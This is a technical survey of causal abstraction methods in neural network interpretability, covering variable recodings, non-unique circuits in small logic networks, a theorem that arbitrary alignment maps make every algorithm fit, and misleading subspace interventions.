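Painting an emerald green sets x₁ to 0. In the new variables, it sets y₁ to whatever y₂ is, so an observed emerald becomes grue and an unobserved one becomes bleen. This is no longer an intervention that sets one variable to a constant. The blocks also fail, because recovering the colour takes both y₁ and y₂, while recovering whether someone has observed the emerald takes y₂ as well. The two concepts can't have separate blocks if both need y₂. The abstraction is still exact under the translated interventions, but it is no longer constructive. (The Othello recoding, from black and white discs to "mine" and "yours", has the same form, with the player to move as the second bit.)

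The translation back is x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂, so green is as easy to define from grue as grue is from green. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains that Goodman's argument depends on this perfect symmetry, because any evidence for the ordinary pattern must then support the grue pattern equally. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes the popular reply that a green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. In the table, changing x₂ leaves x₁ alone and flips y₁. The reply breaks the symmetry by using the causal fact that looking at emeralds doesn't change their colour.

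The theorem also explains the problem with the rotated network in the first section. Its two neurons mix the two inputs, so recoding from inputs to neurons crosses the boundaries between one-variable blocks. The rotation would have been harmless if both inputs had belonged to a single block.

### When mixing blocks does no damage

A recoding that mixes blocks must break at least one abstraction, but it can spare the one a researcher cares about. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four bits in two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). The high-level concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, so each is 1 if the two bits in its block differ. The recoding adds x₃ to both bits of the first block:

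T₊(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (x₁ ⊕ x₃, x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃, x₄)

For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Both concepts equal 1 before and after. Both bits of the first block flip when x₃ is 1 and neither flips when x₃ is 0, so whether they differ never changes.

Setting the first block to (0, 1) in the old variables means setting it to (0, 1) or (1, 0) in the new ones, depending on x₃. This doesn't fix the new bits, but both settings give the concept the same value, so a researcher can choose either and get the same high-level effect.

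### Moving an intervention between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They generated each input, a list of ten numbers, from four random numbers, s₁, u₁, s₂ and u₂. Each list was the sum of one part that depended on s₁ and u₁ and another that depended on s₂ and u₂. The autoencoders compressed each list into two blocks of two numbers, decoded the blocks separately and added the results.

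The high-level concepts were s₁ and s₂. The researchers used examples with known concept values to identify which block of a reference autoencoder represented each concept and to fit a map from block to concept. To set s₁ to a chosen value, they moved its block to the nearest point that the map assigned to that value. They needed this rule because many block values have the same s₁ but different u₁, so the high-level model alone doesn't determine the edit.

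They then trained ten more autoencoders. They fitted a map from each reference block to the matching block in another autoencoder by comparing the compressed versions of the same inputs. With these maps, they could transfer an edit and compare the decoded output with the input that the true generator would have produced if only s₁, or only s₂, had changed.

They measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Before testing any edits, they discarded autoencoders with a reconstruction error above 0.01, which left the reference and four of the ten others. The six they discarded had errors of about 0.1. Across 10,000 interventions, the error was 0.007 in the reference autoencoder and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the other four. Those four had reconstruction errors of about 0.008 without edits, so transferring the edits added little error.

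The result relies on updating the alignment whenever the variables change. If two blocks swap places and a researcher keeps the old labels, an edit meant for s₁ will change s₂. In the experiment, maps between mismatched blocks had errors near 1. The experiment also used an architecture that matched how the data were generated, and the theorem assumes that the blocks and an exact abstraction are already known. Neither the theorem nor the experiment provides a general way to find blocks in a real network.

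### Translations that make valid models invalid

A recoding can preserve the match between two models and still lead to wrong predictions about real actions. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues argued that if one model is an exact transformation of another, both can sensibly count as causal models of the same system. This would explain why we can reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that a system can have many causal representations, but show that exact transformations, and even some stricter kinds of abstraction, don't always preserve interventional validity, which is whether a model correctly predicts the effects of real actions.

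Their counterexample is a lossless recoding. A variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and the available actions can set it to any of the four. The recoding replaces it with two bits. The first bit is 1 for 3 and 4, and the second is 1 for 2 and 4. The bits behave like two independent fair coins, so the new model predicts that setting the second bit to 0 leaves the first equally likely to be 0 or 1. But setting the original variable to 1 makes both bits 0. Under the inclusive interpretation, this counts as setting the second bit to 0, so the prediction is wrong.

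A defender of the new model could reply that setting the number to 1 intervenes on both bits, and that the model correctly predicts the effect. This resembles Sofia's defence but is better justified here, because every available action sets both bits. The two-bit model still misleads anyone who expects to be able to change one bit alone.

A translation can also make an invalid model valid. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent noise, X₃ is their sum plus more noise, and the actions can set X₁, X₂ or both. Under the inclusive interpretation, an action that sets both variables counts as setting X₁ alone, so the model wrongly predicts that X₂ will keep varying. If we replace X₁ and X₂ with their sum, the resulting model predicts X₃ correctly for every action. But this translation does not meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction.

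The sum works because X₁ and X₂ have the same effect on X₃. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast this with total cholesterol, in an example where the heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. A model fitted to the observational data predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the average score by 0.5, but raising LDL by 1 actually raises it by 2. A model with the arrow reversed also fails. Under the inclusive interpretation, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid for interventions on both.

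If every available action changes only one variable, renaming the variables or rescaling each one separately and reversibly keeps a valid model valid, even by this standard. These are the theorem's safe recodings for the case where each block contains one variable. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that neither version of the variables is more causal than the other.

Jørgensen and colleagues also discuss how these problems affect claims about AI. Researchers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings of its answers or on a set of written principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention on honesty. Jørgensen and colleagues treat individual neurons as an exception, because there is little room for dispute about what it means to set a neuron to a value. Other causal models might fit the same activity, but researchers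 have independent grounds for starting from the one that the network's wiring defines. For a trained network, then, the main uncertainty is which high-level variables to use.

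## Small logic networks: counting every causal model that fits

Nobody can list every high-level model that might describe a large language model, but researchers can try to do so for a network of a few neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained such networks to compute logical functions, then counted how many candidate explanations passed the usual tests. They wanted to know whether those tests pick out a single explanation. They call this identifiability, a term from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, determine a unique value for it.

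### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

One of their tasks is XOR, here with inputs A and B. Several algorithms compute it. The P–Q algorithm computes P = A or B and Q = not (A and B), and outputs 1 if both are true. The R–S algorithm computes R = A and not B, and S = (not A) and B, and outputs 1 if either is true.

| A, B | P | Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
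| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate variables differ. When both inputs are 1, for example, the P–Q algorithm has one true intermediate variable and the R–S algorithm has none. We also can't translate either pair into the other. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) give the same values of P and Q, so we can't tell from them which of R and S is true. R and S are both false for (0,0) and (1,1), so we can't tell from them which of P and Q is false.

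### Searching by circuit and by algorithm

Méloux and colleagues divide the methods of mechanistic interpretability into two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that gives the right output on every input on its own. They then look for a reading of the circuit, an assignment of a logical meaning to each neuron that fits the neuron's activity. More than one meaning can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its values in the four rows of the table are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It computes "A or B" if we count any value above 0 as true, and "A and B" if we count only values above 1 as true.

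In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with an algorithm such as P–Q and search the network for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate variables. They test each mapping with interchange interventions, and a perfect mapping has an IIA of 1.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 circuit-reading pairs in total. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only the two algorithms above and still found 159 perfect mappings. Trying more algorithms could only have added to that number.

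Part of the reason is the number of candidates. A network of this size, with two inputs and one output, has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. The 85 perfect circuits are a small fraction of these. With hidden layers of five neurons, there would be 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion possible choices, so many circuits could pass even a very demanding test.

The counts rose steeply as Méloux and colleagues widened the layers. One median count went from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. The counts also changed when a network learned several tasks at once, but the explanation was still not unique. They found 3,209 circuits in an example based on recognising handwritten digits.

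### Do the explanations contradict each other?

These counts show that the tests don't single out one explanation, but they don't show that the surviving explanations contradict each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group, describes them as incompatible. Some probably are, but others may be different descriptions of the same facts.

The simplest case is a change of labels. If a neuron is on when "A or B" is true, then it is off when "neither A nor B" is true. These labels are recodings of each other, so listing both counts one claim twice. Similarly, adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit without giving a new account of how the network works.

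Two algorithms that we can't translate into each other can also both be correct, as in the adding network in the first section. There they described separate groups of neurons, but they can also describe successive stages of one computation. Imagine a network whose neurons are either on or off. Its first hidden layer has three neurons:

R = A and not B  
S = (not A) and B  
T = A and B

Its second hidden layer has two:

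P = R or S or T  
Q = R or S or (not T)

The output is on if P and Q are both on. For every input, P equals "A or B" and Q equals "not (A and B)", so the second layer holds the variables of the P–Q algorithm. Any swap of P or Q has the effect this algorithm predicts, because the output depends only on P and Q.

But the R–S algorithm also passes every swap. For example, in the base (1,1), R and S are off and T is on. If we copy R from the source (1,0), where it is on, the R–S algorithm predicts an output of 1. The network also outputs 1, because R turns on both P and Q. The same holds for every other swap, because "(R or S or T) and (R or S or not T)" is equivalent to "R or S". An enumeration would be right to list both algorithms as perfect explanations of this network, because the network has R and S in one layer and P and Q in the next.

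The two readings of the adding neuron do conflict. If a researcher changes the neuron's value from 2 to 1, "A or B" stays true but "A and B" becomes false. Suppose that, given the reading of the rest of the circuit, this change should alter the output if the neuron stands for "A and B" but not if it stands for "A or B". Then the researcher can make the change and see which reading is wrong. A researcher who only checks that a reading fits the activity on ordinary inputs never runs this test.

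Backup circuits are harder to judge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a minimal example in which an output Y is on if either of two components is on. If both components normally carry the same signal, each alone reproduces Y perfectly, so a circuit search returns two perfect circuits with nothing in common. It is true that each circuit is enough to turn Y on, but false that either is the only thing that does, since Y stays on when a researcher switches off either component alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the paper treats it as the main reason causal methods find too many explanations.

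Larger networks seem to have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer.

### Can sparsity or stricter tests choose?

Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts, as researchers often do, doesn't settle the choice between M and N, which are equally small. It also counts against the correct description, "M or N", which is larger than either. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, many circuits remained after selecting for both accuracy and small size. Changing one component at a time works better. Switching off M alone refutes the claim that only M matters, and switching off N alone refutes the same claim about N. Both results are consistent with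 "M or N".

We might instead train the network to be sparse from the start. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tests this with small networks and logical tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit, while wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. Because many circuits can share one pathway, a high circuit count is not a reliable measure of disagreement.

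Stricter tests can rule out some candidate circuits. The LessWrong post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* ran a toy network on two inputs and moved activity between the runs, treating each candidate circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. Several circuits tied for the top score on sufficiency (whether the circuit's original activity restores the original output when everything else has changed). Several also tied on necessity (whether changing only the circuit disrupts the output). The post then applied the same tests to the surroundings. For instance, if the surroundings alone can restore the output, the circuit must have left something out. One set of neurons scored best on both tests of the surroundings, but different choices of connections among those neurons still tied.

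So far these ties have no general solution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that asking fewer questions can never reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. Researchers can reduce that number by running more kinds of intervention or by restricting the explanations they consider. The paper advises reporting such a restriction as an assumption, because a researcher who considers only two algorithms and finds that one fits has not shown that the network has only one explanation.

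### When two interpretations count as the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The XOR algorithms are not equivalent by this rule. If a network's only hidden neurons compute P and Q, its hidden activity is the same for (0,1) and (1,0), so nothing in it can stand for R or S, and it implements only the P–Q algorithm. The five-neuron network above implements both algorithms. The sets of networks that implement each algorithm therefore overlap but are not equal. Sun and Toneva say that the non-identifiability found by Méloux and colleagues corresponds to exactly this kind of overlap. If two algorithms fit one network, they are compatible in that network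 but may still be different algorithms.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the rule is useless unless we first fix the level of detail. We can summarise any network with a single variable, its output. At that level, two networks that always give the same outputs have the same interpretation, however differently they work inside. We therefore have to choose the variables before we count explanations, and that choice affects how many distinct explanations there are.

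They offer a practical way to check whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make a variant of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they test whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks share an interpretation, both outcomes should be equally likely, which gives a score of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

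To test whether the score was meaningful, they needed networks with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. For each procedure they produced 100 networks of varying size, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks scored high when they used the same procedure and low when they used different ones. Among different procedures, more similar ones scored higher. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the duplicate-finding ones.

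Sun and Toneva then studied two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

This is good evidence that activations contain information about the algorithm that comparing outputs would miss. It doesn't remove the ambiguity within a single network, though. The score doesn't identify which interpretation two networks share, and the comparison's level of detail depends on which components the researchers chose to change.

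### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether it is a problem to have several explanations that fit depends on what an explanation is for. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. If they want to understand the network, and understanding requires a unique explanation, they will need stricter criteria than the current ones. They could also judge an explanation by several kinds of evidence together.

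This pragmatic view is reasonable for prediction but less so for control. Someone who has found only the circuit through M and wants to turn Y off will switch M off and see no change in Y. The explanation through M predicted every ordinary output correctly and passed the circuit test, but it fails in practical uses that depend on N, such as this one.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a general version of this reply. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Their examples include edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They don't require one true explanation either, but they want researchers to state what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions they have in mind, and which explanations they can't distinguish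 with their evidence (an "equivalence class").

A researcher who had tested each component only in isolation would have to report three possible explanations for Y: it depends on M alone, it depends on N alone, or either one is enough to turn it on. All three imply that switching off both components turns Y off, so the researcher can assert this without knowing which explanation is correct. Their predictions differ when only one component is switched off, so the researcher should leave that result open or run the test.

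Few papers include such a statement. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims. In a second check, two human coders found no such section in 30 papers. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 papers could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Commonly, researchers find a circuit for a behaviour and then describe it as "the" circuit.

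How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone steering a model's behaviour may only need to know which block of dimensions holds a concept, and can ignore the kind of recoding within blocks that Zaghw and colleagues proved harmless. Editing one piece of knowledge without changing its neighbours requires identifying the individual variables.

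## An equality task and untrained networks: what happens when any mapping is allowed

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of individual neurons. DAS allows more matches, because a researcher can rotate the activations before choosing the groups. Sutter and colleagues let the alignment map be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an exact abstraction of every network that solves the task, so the interventional test cannot rule out any of these algorithms.

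The theorem concerns interchange interventions. These are the assumptions:

- We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that answer outright.
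- The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 if their numbers have unlimited precision, even though networks appear to discard information as they go. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare.

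### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the equality task, with the base (1,1,2,3) and the source (4,4,5,6). One algorithm keeps the left equality as its only intermediate variable. Moving the source's left equality into the base leaves the left pair equal and the right pair unequal, so this algorithm predicts False. Another algorithm keeps the identity of the first object. Moving the source's first object into the base gives (4,1,2,3), in which neither pair matches, so this algorithm predicts True.

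Suppose the base is number 17 in the list of inputs and the source is number 42. For a layer with two neurons, we can choose an alignment map that turns the base's activations into (17, 17) and the source's into (42, 42). The first coordinate stands for the high-level variable, and the second is spare. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17).

No ordinary input produces (42, 17), so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. The 42 identifies the source and the 17 identifies the base, so we can work out what either algorithm predicts. We choose unused activations that make the network answer False to support the left-equality algorithm, or True to support the first-object algorithm. With the matching choice, either algorithm passes this swap, and we can treat every other swap the same way.

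We never run out of unused activations. If one setting of the activations makes the network strictly prefer an answer, every setting close enough to it does too. Even an infinite list could not include all of these nearby settings, but it could include every input and swap.

The network only turns the final activations into an answer, while the map contains the algorithm's logic. The map must be reversible but need not be continuous, so it can assign unrelated numbers to almost identical activations. The two algorithms don't contradict each other, because each map makes a different change to the neurons. Both claims are true of the network, but neither explains how it handles ordinary inputs.

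### Three kinds of map on the equality task

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that researchers can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and each object was a list of four random numbers. It solved the equality task with over 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of alignment map:

- A neuron-aligned map leaves the activations alone and searches for the best neurons to swap.
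- A linear map rotates the activations, as in DAS.
- A non-linear map is itself a reversible neural network, in this case with ten layers.

The linear and non-linear maps were trained on 1,280,000 swaps, and IIA was measured on 10,000 new ones. The high-level models were the three from the original DAS experiments.

For the two models that use equalities, neuron-aligned maps generally had the lowest IIA. Linear maps did well in the earlier layers, but their IIA fell substantially in the third. Non-linear maps had near-perfect IIA in every layer.

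The non-linear result casts doubt on what linear maps alone might suggest, that the equalities are present early in the network and gone by the third layer. It doesn't show that the equalities are still there, though, because non-linear maps also reached an IIA above 0.8, well above chance, in the first layer of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually, as the network trained.

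The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. Memorisation can't explain their scores either, because the objects were random and the test swaps almost certainly contained objects that were not in the training data. Training the map must have given it a general way to compare objects, which the untrained networks lacked.

The model with the first object as its variable stayed at about 0.5 under all three kinds of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The trained map was probably not complex enough. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored above 0.99 on them, but with 1,280,000 it never scored above 0.55, even on its training data.

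The network's activations suggest why this variable is hard to recover. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same two equality values were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs with different equality values were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. Information about the first object remains only in tiny differences between activations. Limiting a map's complexity can therefore still rule out some hypotheses in practice, even when the map is non-linear.

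### Networks with a known algorithm

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to compute "b and (a or c)", where a, b and c are each true if two objects are equal. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", then checks whether either is true. The other computes b and "a or c", then checks whether both are true. As with the XOR algorithms, we can't translate one pair of intermediate variables into the other.

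Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of the second layer, and others to hold the second algorithm's variables there. With neuron-aligned and linear maps, the algorithm used in training scored perfectly in that layer. The other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first group of networks and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

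This is the clearest evidence that a flexible map can hide a real difference, because the researchers knew the right answer. It is weaker evidence that linear maps find the right algorithm in general, because the variables were in individual neurons.

### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also studied language models with the indirect object identification task, in which a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. For example, "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Ann".

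The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The answer is the second name if the order is ABAB (Ann, Ben, Ann) and the first if it is ABBA (Ann, Ben, Ben). Suppose the example above is the base, and the source is a sentence about Carl and Dana in which Carl gives something to Dana. Moving the source's name order into the base should change the answer from "Ann" to "Ben".

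The researchers used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and made the swaps in the middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes. It matched the two small models less well after training, even though they had by then learned a good deal about language. The researchers suggest that late in training the small models' activations come to point in similar directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

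The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

These results mostly held when the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start. One version never learned the task. In another, they found no good alignment even with non-linear maps, probably because they hadn't trained the maps well enough.

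### Testing the map on new names

In the main experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the names did. A complex map could therefore have learned facts about particular names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that weren't in the training data, the trained and untrained versions of the largest model gave very different results:

| Model | Names in the test | Linear map | Non-linear map |
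|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Also in training | Close to perfect | Perfect or nearly so |
| Untrained | Also in training | Well short of perfect | Perfect or nearly so |
| Trained | New | Reasonably high | Perfect |
| Untrained | New | No alignment | No alignment |

So the false match, unlike the match in the trained model, depended on familiar names. This is a good reason to test alignment maps on new kinds of input as well as new examples. It also suggests that researchers can learn from a non-linear map without assuming that the network's variables are linear.

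Testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a false match, though. On the equality task, maps for untrained networks worked on new objects, because the map can learn by itself to compare two lists of numbers. Researchers therefore also need to run the same test on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as high, the score may come from the map rather than from anything the trained network learned.

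### Triviality arguments

Philosophers had a similar debate long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. According to an early theory, a physical object runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this theory makes running a program trivial. For example, a rock passes through a series of states as it warms in the sun, and we could label those states with the steps of almost any program.

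David Chalmers replied that each part of a program's state must correspond to a separate part of the object, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction makes similar demands. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem is therefore an even stronger triviality argument, since it meets the causal demands and every network still implements every algorithm.

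A circuit for the equality task illustrates the problem. One gate computes the left equality, but nothing uses its result. Another gate computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The "right equality" can then be defined as whether the two gates agree. This definition is correct on ordinary inputs, and the recoding is reversible, so the circuit counts as computing both equalities and comparing them.

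To set the left equality to False in this circuit, we must set the first gate to False and also change the second gate's rule so that it outputs True exactly when the last two objects differ. On (1,1,2,3), the output then changes from False to True, as the algorithm predicts. But the circuit never compares the two equalities, so the correct output comes from our change to the second gate's rule.

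Geiger and colleagues accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the translation to control it, but they hold that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the variable we found was at most sameness within a limited domain.

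This reply works well for the untrained networks. A researcher who says that such a network solves the equality task by comparing two equalities will wrongly predict that it answers correctly when nobody intervenes. Unlike an IIA score, this prediction is about the network's ordinary behaviour, which doesn't depend on the choice of map.

Geiger and colleagues also cite some evidence that the approach works on real models, from experiments by Jing Huang and others on tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two limits. Causal variables that the researchers had located with linear maps helped them predict how a model would behave after superficial changes to the task, such as switching from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

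### Inputs outside the test

An abstraction can pass every test on one set of inputs and still be wrong about what causes the output. For example, a network might take two inputs, a and b, and output a copy of a. If researchers test it only on (0,0) and (1,1), a high-level model in which b determines the output predicts every output correctly. They can label the neuron that carries a as the variable for b, and when they intervene on it, the output will still change as the model predicts. But for the input (1,0), the model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

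More tests would expose this mistake, but no finite set of tests can rule out every mistake of this kind. For any abstraction that is valid on the tested inputs, we can describe another network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on an untested one. A guarantee about new inputs therefore requires an assumption about the network, such as that it processes similar inputs in similar ways.

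A researcher could instead state the condition under which the explanation holds, in this case that a equals b. The predictions would then be correct, but b still wouldn't be the cause, so changing b alone wouldn't change the output. Explanations with conditions are still useful, because networks often learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones.

### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction fails

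In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find such conditions. They start with the inputs the network answers correctly and an alignment whose IIA is above chance but not perfect. They link two inputs if swaps between them, in both directions, give the outputs the high-level model predicts. Then they look for a large group of inputs, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

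The first test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are comparisons between words in the input. It started with a deliberately poor hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer. At one early position in the network, this variable had an IIA of about 0.78. The position carried r, which matches the answer whenever "p and q" is false, as it was in the main bucket.

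Li and colleagues then added "p and q" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and found that this variable could be split into p and q. They concluded that the network computes "(p and q) or r" rather than "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same output. This is good evidence that the network uses the first algorithm's variables. It doesn't rule out that the network also contains the second algorithm's variables, since one network can implement two XOR algorithms.

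In a second test, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten statements about who filled which container with which drink, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Swaps worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. When a classifier selected inputs using only position, the IIA on those inputs was 90%. When a second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, the IIA was 98%, possibly because it detected a distinction that position doesn't capture.

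The third case shows why researchers should check what a bucket contains. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the variable for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, but the overall IIA was only 14.3%. They found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. But swapping the language variable between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. The high scores therefore don't show that the model has a general language variable, and Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the failed swaps between languages.

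Choosing the inputs after seeing the results gives researchers more freedom, much as a more flexible map does. The classifier limits this freedom because it has to select suitable inputs in advance. But Li and colleagues tested it only on new inputs of the same kind, and their method needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from. Most of their hypotheses also had only one variable.

### Is linearity a discovery or an assumption?

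Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of map as a dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, they can find any variable they like. An earlier debate about probes raised the same problem, since a sufficiently complex probe can learn a concept by itself. Researchers suggested measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution.

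An independent reason to expect linear variables is that each layer starts by forming weighted sums, so later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists make a similar argument for using linear methods to look for information in the brain. The Pythia results are consistent with this expectation, since the linear scores rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify the inference formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task.

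Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. Most researchers had searched only with linear maps, which weakens the evidence that no such variable exists. Some variables do have curved shapes. For example, language models can represent the days of the week on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can still isolate it, but a straight line from one day to another leaves the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line changes with changes that follow the curve.

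Linearity is therefore an assumption in any experiment that uses only linear maps. A high DAS score shows that a linear map is enough for the swaps tested, but a low score could mean either that the variable is missing or that its encoding is non-linear. The assumption has reasonable support for many variables in trained language models. The case for it is stronger when a simple map works on the trained network, fails on an untrained one, and helps to predict what the trained network does with new inputs. The same comparisons would also be useful for non-linear maps, provided researchers report how complex the map had to be.

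Another option is to restrict the activations that a swap produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that DAS and other common methods often produce activations unlike those from ordinary inputs, and proposes a training penalty to keep them closer. This may prevent some misleading results, but closeness alone wouldn't block the theorem. The unused activations in the proof can be arbitrarily close to ordinary ones that already give the required answer, so the map's complexity would still need a limit. Requiring the map to be linear isn't a complete safeguard either, since *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even rotations can fit spurious features.

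## A false link from gender to verb number: variables created by the search method

A linear map can't simply memorise the right output for every swap, as the map in the previous section's proof does. But a search over linear maps can still combine unrelated parts of a network into one variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens in a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons:

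h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call h₂ dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. We can get the same result without changing h₃ if we use a rotation that lets us swap the sum h₁ + h₂ while keeping the difference h₁ − h₂ fixed. The source's sum is 5 and the base's difference is 1, so the swap gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output, 2h₂ + h₃, is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The information about the source comes from h₁, but the output changes because the swap alters h₂, which stays at 0 for all ordinary inputs.

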